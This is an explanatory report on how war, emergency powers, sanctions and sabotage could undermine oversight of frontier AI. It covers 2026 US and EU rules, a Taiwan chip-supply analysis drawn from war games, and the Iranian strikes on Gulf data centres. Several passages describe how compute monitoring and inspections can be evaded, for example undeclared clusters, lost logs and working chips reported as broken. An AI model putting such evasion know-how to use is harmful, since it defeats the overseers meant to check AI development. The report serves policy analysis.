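# How war, emergency powers, sanctions and sabotage can break oversight of AI

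## What oversight of AI rests on and what a crisis can remove

Oversight of AI is the ability of a regulator, inspector, auditor, court or legislature to see what an AI developer is doing, check it and have it stopped. The arrangements in place in December 2026 took shape in peacetime. They depend on inspectors being able to reach the people and machines they inspect, existing law remaining in force, and the company that made the promises still running the computers. A war, a declared emergency, a round of sanctions or an act of sabotage can remove any of these conditions, sometimes within a day.

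There is little direct evidence of how a crisis would affect oversight of AI. No inspector is known to have entered an AI data centre under a treaty, so predictions of how such an inspection would fare in a crisis have to draw on war games, the record of weapons inspectors, a few real attacks and government interventions, and untried proposals.

### Chips, training runs and weights

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. A large model needs thousands of these chips working as one machine, with fast cables between them and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Few companies can make the best chips. For these reasons, compute is the easiest part of AI for an outsider to find and count.

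A training run is the process that produces a model. The chips work through an enormous body of text and other data, and at each step the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its predictions improve. A frontier training run is one that aims to match or beat the most capable models in existence. Developers state its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. For the main stage of training a rule of thumb gives the total:

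FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion adjustable numbers on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A good AI chip of the 2023 generation can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 20,000 of them would finish the training in about three months and draw close to 30 megawatts. The largest developers now have many times that number of chips. They also spend heavily on later stages that the formula leaves out, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

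Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At two bytes each, the invented model's 500 billion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, with far fewer chips than training took. The weights are therefore easy to carry off, even though the site that produced them is hard to hide. An inspector who cannot monitor a site for a week may return to find every chip in place and still not know whether a copy of the weights has left the building.

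### What an overseer depends on

To do the job at all, an overseer needs:

- entry to the sites, so that someone can count the chips and compare the count with the baseline, meaning the agreed inventory of chips, sites and models against which an inspector checks later declarations;
- staff who may travel, which takes visas, flights, an insurer willing to cover the trip and a home government that will let them go;
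- intact logs of what the chips ran and when;
- power and network links, without which cameras, meters and remote monitoring software stop working;
- legal authority to demand all this, with a court or ministry willing to back the demand;
- a developer that still controls its own facility, and can therefore open the door, answer questions and switch the machines off.

Some of these losses are temporary, such as the loss of travel while an airport is closed, but a gap in the logs is usually permanent. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where controlled material or equipment is and how its owner has used it. Once that record is broken, returning inspectors have to rebuild the inventory and may never learn what happened while they were away.

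Engineers have to decide in advance whether monitored equipment that loses its network link to the monitor will keep running (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed), and in a war either choice causes trouble.

The developer's control of its own building is the easiest item on the list to overlook, because nearly every rule and promise now in force applies to a company. If soldiers or a ministry run the site, the company may be willing to comply but unable to.

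### Oversight in December 2026

In the European Union, oversight rests on statute. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Heavier duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The invented model above would be at six times that threshold. The Commission's powers cover a company's documents and models, but the articles on general-purpose models give it no right to enter a data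 centre, and a developer that does not sell in Europe has little reason to comply with its requests.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as American lawyers explained in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Its main federal instrument for reviewing models is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, President Trump told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according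 to Slaughter and May. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The 30 days are counted back from a release, so under the order's wording, a company that trains a model and uses it only in-house never triggers the review. The test also covers only cyber capabilities. The scheme therefore lets reviewers see some finished products but very little of the training.

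The White House had finished its detailed framework for testing AI models by early August. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials had also told American developers that the review would skip open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from Chinese rivals. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether a company in the scheme may also show its model to foreign governments.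 An allied testing body would want to know that before a crisis.

Observers disagree about how voluntary the review is, and Conner's own title calls it a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the government directed Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off every user. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argued that the review had no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. She accepted that pre-release review is reasonable in principle, but proposed publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods secret, as export-control officials have long done with encryption. Published thresholds matter even more in an emergency, because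 they give companies and courts a standard to hold officials to, and there is very little they can do without one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence.) Six companies signed the one-page document, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They promised internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to maintain those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, but it covers training, which the June review does not. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says such commitments could in time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that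 did not sign.

Little of this oversight was in place by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. The companies were to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, the target date for a first compliance review by the board committees. Nobody has clearly been given the job of checking that the companies meet these commitments. The libertarian Cato Institute made this complaint in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, though it worried more that the executive has too much discretion over AI firms. The auditor also works under a contract with the company, so if someone else takes control of the company's data centre, the auditor has no contractual claim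 on them.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body with the technical staff for such checks. It is small, with 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people AP spoke to feared political interference, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISSI money and attention. Either way, the arrangement is a weakness for oversight in an emergency, because the officials who test the models would answer to the same office that might want the models quickly.

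Most binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has new laws on validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring noted. California's older frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state was still deciding how to implement it when Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify* in November. These state laws bind companies and would have little force against a federal agency that ran the same models itself.

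Outside evaluators form another layer of oversight, still largely by invitation. OpenAI has said it will allow what the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, cautiously called "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would require companies to accept government evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other serious federal proposals, MONITOR and FRONTIER, which rely on independent verification organisations. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Most of the SAFE bill would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt work.

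No treaty provides for inspection of AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI relies on reports from its member states and gives inspectors no right of entry. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* mentions an agreement between the United States and China only as something Washington might one day want to pursue.

Proposals for such a regime generally start with the chips, because weights are easy to copy. Inspectors would keep an inventory of chips, ideally by serial number from the factory onwards. They would visit declared sites to confirm that the chips are there, and look for undeclared sites through power use, satellite pictures and purchase records. The hardest task would be checking workloads, meaning what the chips compute, for instance by rerunning a sample of the work and comparing the results with the developer's logs. Each check depends on the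 one before, since even a perfect log from a declared site proves little if nobody knows how many chips are elsewhere.

### Three ways in which oversight fails

A crisis can damage these arrangements in three ways. The examples are invented.

A crisis can force inspectors to leave while the work they monitor continues. Suppose two inspectors live near a data centre and visit it every week. A missile warning closes the airport and their embassy orders them home, but the company still has power and continues its training run. When the inspectors return four months later, the chip count is correct, but the logs for eleven of the weeks are missing. The company says they were lost when it hastily moved its storage to a safer building, which may well be true.

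Monitored AI work can stop while unmonitored work continues. Training or deployment is monitored if an outside body can observe it under a law, contract or agreement, and unmonitored if no outside body can observe it because it is secret, exempt or undeclared. Suppose the chips at a country's declared sites need a new permission code every month, and new sanctions forbid the foreign firm that issues the codes from dealing with that country. The declared sites shut down, but a military cluster that was never in the inventory keeps training. Inspectors correctly see no activity at the declared sites, but they cannot see the military project, which is now the country's most advanced.

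Control can also pass to a body outside the overseer's authority. Suppose a defence ministry takes over a commercial data centre under an emergency law. The same engineers work there, but the ministry's officers now decide what they train. When the regulator writes to the company, the company truthfully replies that it no longer runs the models. The regulator has no authority over the ministry either, because the regulator's statute does not cover defence. The people now watching the work may do so with great care, but none of them has the right to stop it on the public's behalf.

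Fail-open equipment makes unseen work more likely, and fail-closed equipment makes it more likely that only the monitored side stops, so guarding against one of these failures increases the risk of the other. Different failures also need different repairs. Logs can undo much of the harm from unseen work if they survive, but they don't help with an undeclared cluster, which somebody first has to find. Where a ministry has taken control, better monitoring equipment would not help, because the overseer has lost the right of access, and only a legislature, a court or the government itself can restore it.

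## How a conflict over Taiwan would change who has AI chips

Most plans for monitoring AI start by counting chips, and most of the best chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, even data centres far from the fighting would stop receiving new chips and would struggle to replace the ones they have. No such conflict has happened, so the evidence comes from war games, trade figures and calculations.

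### From design to data centre

AI chips are usually designed in the United States by companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which own no advanced factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips for others, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in a plant called a fab. This takes roughly three months for an advanced chip. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that produce it (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026).

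The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 per cent for SMIC of China, according to ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's figure includes its factories abroad, so Taiwan's own share is somewhat different. It also includes cheap chips for televisions and laptops. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) puts TSMC's share of advanced chips above 90 per cent.

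The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory made mostly in South Korea. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* describes packaging as the industry's tightest bottleneck. Much of the new capacity is being built in Taiwan. TSMC is adding three packaging plants at a site in the south of the island where two already operate. Qin and Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the nearby town of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

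Assemblers then build the packaged chips into servers and racks for data centres. AMD depends on Taiwanese firms such as Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec to assemble its Helios system, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The big Taiwanese assemblers also have factories in Mexico, the United States and South-East Asia, so assembly is probably the easiest step to move.

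A buyer can't escape the dependence by switching to another designer, because TSMC makes the rival chips too, including OpenAI's first in-house chip. In the papers for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 that a military conflict or blockade could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips. Efforts to build capacity elsewhere "may not produce adequate compute to materially reduce these concentration risks" in the foreseeable future, the company said, as ANI reported. Companies list a wide range of possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this was not a forecast of war. But the industry has little spare capacity even in peacetime, and Anthropic also disclosed that TSMC had at times failed to meet demand and left Anthropic short of chips.

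TSMC's main alternative to Taiwan is its site in Phoenix, Arizona. The first fab there has made chips in volume since late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process (a smaller number means a newer generation). TSMC is installing equipment in the second fab and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). That would be TSMC's first 3-nanometre production outside Taiwan, according to *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度*, from the Taiwanese outlet People News. Equipment should start arriving at the third fab in September 2027, and site preparation for the fourth was under way in July, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth phase on 4 December. It plans to build ten fabs and two packaging plants in total, at a cost of 265 billion dollars.

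TSMC plans to open a chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, an executive said in Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026). Other firms package chips outside Taiwan, but they handle far fewer of the large AI processors. For the next two or three years, many AI wafers made in Phoenix will still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged, and a blockade would strand them.

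### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published war games on both an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan. Players in the blockade games tracked ships, fuel and electricity but not chips, so the claims below about fabs are inferred from those results.

The mildest case is a customs quarantine, in which China would order ships bound for Taiwan to stop at Chinese ports for inspection and call this law enforcement. Unlike a blockade, a quarantine is not an act of war, as Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). At the lowest level of force in the CSIS games, China's coast guard and maritime militia board and seize ships without opening fire, and trade between Taiwan and the mainland continues. Taiwan's own forces could defeat this, but commercial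 shipping companies would stop sailing to the island anyway, and gas tankers would be the most urgent loss.

Finished chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, because they are light and very valuable. A quarantine that covered only ships would not stop them while aircraft flew and the fabs had power. But Swift noted that Beijing could justify a quarantine by alleging breaches of Chinese law on chipmaking or exports. If China then extended its inspections to air freight, it could keep the fabs running by letting fuel and food through, and decide which foreign customers received the chips. American developers might get none while others were supplied as usual. This is the only case in which chip exports could continue but go to different owners. None of the CSIS games tested it, and Taiwan would have strong reasons to refuse the inspections.

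CSIS ran 26 games for the blockade study, 21 with the level of force fixed in advance and five in which the players chose it. The games were set in 2028 and lasted up to 20 turns, each representing a week. The designers assumed that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons. In every scenario, natural gas ran out in about 10 days. Without resupply, coal lasted 7 weeks and oil 20 weeks. If nothing got through, electricity fell to a fifth of normal by week nine, enough only for emergency services. In a variant with larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan still had 80 per cent of normal power in week eight.

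These fuel figures are more dependable than the battle results because they come largely from dividing stocks by daily use. On these figures, the fabs would struggle in the second week, when the gas ran out, and would stop by about the second month unless convoys arrived. The exact date would depend on rationing. Taiwan's government, which has powers to mobilise private industry, might favour the fabs for a while because of their export earnings, but it would have to choose between supplying them and supplying hospitals.

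Whether convoys arrive depends mainly on the United States. When Taiwan fought alone, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 per cent of inbound ships, even with the Taiwanese navy fully committed. In one game with American escorts, electricity dropped to 35 per cent of normal but recovered completely by week 20, though more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. The fighting was hard to contain in the five open-ended games. Naval forces fired on each other in all five, and two ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

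A war elsewhere can disrupt the same supplies. Taiwan imports 97 per cent of its energy, and before the 2026 Gulf war Qatar was one of its main gas suppliers. Qatar's natural gas also yields a large share of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Fighting that closes the Strait of Hormuz therefore threatens both supplies. We can't infer from this dependence how many cargoes Taiwan lost in 2026. In a Gulf war, Taiwan can bid for gas from Australia or the United States, and chipmakers can draw on stored helium. A blockade of the island would also stop the replacement cargoes.

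During a blockade, the fabs would stay under Taiwanese control, idle but probably undamaged. Buyers could still get chips that had already left for assembly plants abroad. Data centres in Japan, South Korea, Malaysia or Singapore could keep working, though without replacement parts, and inspectors could still visit them. Japan would be the exception if the war spread. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reported that TSMC's chairman said in October that the company's second fab in Japan would start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. That alternative source would be within range of the missiles fired at Japan in two of the war games.

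An invasion would stop chip production fastest. Cancian and Heginbotham ran an invasion wargame 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023). They set it in 2026, and most games covered three to four weeks of fighting, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The base scenario assumed that American forces would fight directly for Taiwan, as The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) noted. In most scenarios Taiwan, Japan and the United States defeated the landing, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy. A short power cut can ruin the wafers a fab is processing, and its engineers would not come to work under bombardment. Chip exports would probably end within days, whichever side won.

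If China won, it would hold the chip factories but might not be able to run them. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. There is no public record of anyone using such a switch in a war. The switch might not matter much, because the machines need constant servicing and spare parts from abroad and would eventually break down without them.

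China is also unlikely to blockade Taiwan first and invade later. Eric Heginbotham, one of the designers of both games, told FlightGlobal that China probably has the resources for only one, since either would use up ships and aircraft needed for the other. So a blockade is more likely to leave the fabs idle under Taiwan's government than to give China working ones.

### What a halt does to the stock of chips

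Let S be the computing power of all the AI chips installed in the world. If deliveries continue, S grows by a factor g each year. If they stop, a share d fails each year and nobody replaces it. After one year:

with deliveries: g × S

after a halt: (1 − d) × S

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in early 2026 that total AI computing power had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Its estimate a year earlier, for Nvidia's chips alone, was 2.3 times a year. The value of d can be estimated from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faulty chip memory 72 times. Those 220 faults are equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. That rate is probably too high for permanent losses, since technicians can repair some faults or clear them with a restart, though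 chips that nobody can replace will also age.

| Time since the halt | Growth continues at 3.3 a year | Growth continues at 2.3 a year | No deliveries, 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 S | 1.5 S | 0.95 S |
| 1 year | 3.3 S | 2.3 S | 0.91 S |
| 2 years | 10.9 S | 5.3 S | 0.83 S |

On the faster growth estimate, a year without new chips would leave the world with little more than a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Almost all of that shortfall would be lost growth rather than broken chips, so the uncertainty about the failure rate, d, hardly matters at first.

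The stock of installed AI chips would keep growing for a while after a conflict stopped exports from Taiwan, because some chips would already have left the island. If the stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, one month's deliveries add about 10 per cent to it, so three months' worth of chips in warehouses and assembly plants elsewhere would add roughly 30 per cent.

Production would not stop everywhere. In a normal year the industry has to deliver (g − 1 + d) × S, here 2.39 times the existing stock S, to cover both growth and failures. Replacing failed chips alone takes only d × S, or 0.09 S, which is about 4 per cent of normal deliveries. Samsung and the plants in Arizona might well supply that much if they could package the chips they made. A long halt would therefore be more likely to keep the world's stock level than to shrink it.

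Individual countries would fare very differently, though. Suppose one group of countries has 10 units of AI compute and buys all its chips from Taiwan, while a rival has 1 unit and doubles it every year with chips from its own factories. In peacetime, the first group's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so after one year it has 33 units and the rival has 2. If the supply from Taiwan stops, the first group falls to 9.1, 8.3 and then 7.5 units over three years, while the rival grows to 2, 4 and then 8 units and is ahead by the end of the third year.

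The numbers are invented and overstate how well the rival would do. China is the obvious rival, but its factories rely on some foreign equipment, which a war would cut off, and the United States would have the chip factories in Arizona. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would still favour whoever could make chips at home, and the present leader would lose the most.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and elsewhere believe the chip industry protects the island, because both China and the United States would lose too much from a war. They call this the silicon shield.

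Pham and Scholten accept that the chip trade deters war but think the usual explanation is wrong. They argue that Taiwan's fabs deter invasion because they need Dutch machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals, all of which a conqueror would lose access to. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would be a reason to invade, as oil fields and farmland have been, since China could capture them and take the lead in the industry. On this view, the whole supply network provides the deterrence, and goods can deter an attacker only if the attacker can neither seize them nor buy them elsewhere.

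That works well if China would go to war to seize Taiwan's fabs, but the Council on Foreign Relations article questions whether Beijing has that motive. China's leaders wanted to rule Taiwan long before anyone trained a large AI model. Chinese regulators are also considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC, which a government that wanted the island for its fabs would be unlikely to do. And if China learns to do without Taiwanese chips, the threat of losing them will deter it less.

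Chips are only part of the cost of a war, however. Cancian cites estimates of one-year world losses ranging from $2 trillion for a blockade without lethal force to $10 trillion for a war in which the United States fights. In such a war, China's losses would probably be second only to Taiwan's. The prospect of these losses is a stronger deterrent than the fabs alone, but a Chinese government that started a blockade would already have estimated them and decided to bear them.

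Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that TSMC's huge investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe that gives the United States an economic interest in defending Taiwan and draws it into a war with a nuclear power. He thinks protecting factories cannot justify such a war. He assumes the shield could work much as Taipei hopes, by making American intervention more likely. But the same investment could eventually weaken the shield, because the United States would have less to lose in Taiwan if it made and packaged its own chips.

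The silicon shield argument assumes that stopping Taiwan's fabs would hurt China too much for an attack to be worthwhile. But a government that thought it was losing the AI race might care more about how badly a halt would hurt its rival, and idle fabs would hurt that rival as much as captured ones. Nothing in these sources suggests that Beijing is planning on this basis. The risk would still grow if American developers became more dependent on Taiwan while Chinese developers became less so.

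Nobody can directly test whether Taiwan's chip industry deters war. Swift complained that strategists credit their own policies whenever a war fails to break out, without studying why it didn't. Taiwan has had both a leading chip industry and peace for decades, but that is weak evidence that the industry prevented a war.

### Counting chips and taking them

A halt in the supply of new AI chips should make inspections easier. Normally, new chips arrive constantly, so any inventory is soon out of date. If no more were coming, an inspector with a complete list would only need to check that the same chips were still in the same places. Any chip found elsewhere would have to be missing from a location on the list.

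No international body has a list of AI chips and their owners. Compiling one during a war would mean asking owners to declare their hardware just as its price was soaring. China would also keep making chips out of outsiders' sight, so its stock could still grow after supply to other countries had stopped.

Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If the list covers a million chips and 9 per cent fail in the first year, owners would report 90,000 dead, and some of those might be running in another building. The hypothetical training run described earlier needed only 20,000. Inspectors would have to collect the dead chips or watch someone destroy them. Technicians would also be taking parts from broken servers, so serial numbers would no longer match the machines on the list. A halt therefore makes counting easier only if inspectors already have a baseline and can account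 for the broken hardware.

A conflict over Taiwan would also change how governments get chips. While supply is growing threefold a year, they can usually order more computing power when they want it, but if deliveries stopped, they could gain chips quickly only by taking them from someone else.

There is no wartime record of governments seizing AI chips, but merchant ships offer a useful comparison because they were the scarce asset in the blockade games. Cancian and his co-authors assume that China would impound Taiwanese-owned ships in its ports. They urge Taiwan to make every ship with Taiwanese owners subject to requisition in an emergency, whatever flag it flies. This would treat private property registered abroad as a national reserve, and they note that the United States took control of American-owned ships under the Panamanian flag in the Second World War.

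A data centre is harder to requisition than a ship when it and its owner are in different countries. If an American company owned a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian government could send police to the building, but the company could cut off remote access and erase the model weights. The government would then have the chips but not the model, and neither side could carry on the work as before. A government could much more easily take over a data centre on its own soil if it controlled the company's staff as well as the building.

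Shipping also gives some idea of how much owners might hide. After invading Ukraine, Russia bought hundreds of old tankers through intermediaries and shell companies to evade sanctions. The ghost fleet's share of oil tankers using Russian ports rose from 6 per cent before the invasion to 35 per cent by early 2025. Chips are far easier to move than tankers, and a small cluster is fairly easy to conceal, but a large one is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026 gave owners another reason for secrecy, because attackers could use an inventory of chip locations made for inspectors to choose targets.

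## What the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres did to computing and AI plans

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Unlike the Taiwan war games, the attacks provide real evidence of damage, repair times and lost records.

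### From the first strikes to the lost data

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The drone may have narrowly missed the data centre or been aimed at something else, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

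The drones themselves seem to have destroyed fairly few computers. An internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider and described in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, listed 14 server racks out of service and another five affected in the worst-hit building. Firefighting water had also got into the building, and the cooling had failed. The document recorded only an indirect hit and a smaller fire at a second building, although AWS had publicly said that drones directly struck two. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most data centres have their cooling units and generators in the open, so an attacker can shut down a data centre without touching the server halls.

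Several large UAE banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. AWS told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Careem did so overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back.

AWS was soon trying to make repairs while attacks continued. On 23 March it said drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain operation again and that it was helping customers move elsewhere (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's site after an Iranian strike, and Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have destroyed the Amazon data centre. AWS lost a second part of its Bahrain operation that month, which took the entire operation offline. On 30 April it said its UAE operation was "currently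 unable to reliably support customer applications" (W.Media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*).

In July the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor any Bahraini or American official had responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. AWS's Bahrain operation had already been offline for about three months, so even a successful strike would have interrupted little or no customer work, though it could have made recovery harder.

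On 15 September, AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE operation. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that most Bahrain customers had moved before the April shutdown, and that AWS had exhausted every option for recovering the data the others had left there. Work continued on the other two parts of the UAE operation. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, about a year after the first strike.

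### Why nearby backups failed

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and had 39 regions in March. Each region has at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with its own power, cooling and network connections, built far enough from the other zones that a fire or flood should affect only one zone. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*.

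The zones are close together so that data can be copied between them quickly. A bank, for example, may want to write each payment to two zones before confirming it to the customer. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre, so nobody notices the delay. Copying every payment to another continent would take far longer. Customers can also keep copies in a distant region, but they generally have to arrange and pay for this themselves.

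This design works well if failures are unrelated. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in any month. The chance that at least two fail in the same month is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If failures were unrelated, two zones would fail in the same month about once in 280 years. But an attacker who has hit one zone usually has the means and the motive to hit another. If the loss of one zone gave even a 50 per cent chance of losing a second that month, a double failure would happen about once every six years. These probabilities are invented, but the Gulf attacks showed that failures can't be assumed to be unrelated. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the 1 March strikes put two of the UAE region's three zones offline together.

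Customers of the Bahrain region were luckier because it lost one zone in March and the second only in April, which gave them several weeks to get their data out. If Iran had knocked out both on the first day, the permanent losses would probably have been much larger.

### Iran's reasons and military use of the cloud

Iran's Fars news agency said the first attack targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of data centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, though a drone strike is a poor way to learn that. The Guards later called the April strike retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. They said the strike they claimed in July was retaliation for American attacks on an unfinished nuclear power plant. In another July statement, which NDTV carried, they said the Bahrain data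 centre played a major role in supplying information to the American army.

There is no public evidence that any military used the damaged Gulf sites, though the American military does use Amazon's cloud. AWS is one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth 9 billion dollars, and several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. American rules normally keep the military's cloud data inside the United States or on military premises. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that sensitive government work ran only in American facilities, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

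Iran is highly unlikely to have known whether the sites did military work, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Cloud companies don't publish their customer lists or say where each customer's work runs. RUSI thinks Iran may also have wanted to disrupt daily life and hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. Iran could pursue both aims without knowing who used the servers, and both fit the later threats against a long list of technology companies.

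### What the law of armed conflict allows

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. It is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but it binds them as customary law.

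Just Security's analysis applies the test to each site individually, so a Pentagon contract with Amazon does not make every Amazon data centre a lawful target. A site may be a target if it is now training, updating or running a military AI model, but not merely because it once trained one. The attacker must establish the site's current military use before striking and, under the prevailing view, must treat the site as civilian if in doubt. An attack launched to discover whether a site has a military role would therefore be unlawful. The analysis does not reach a final verdict on the March strikes because too little is public about what the sites did and what Iran knew.

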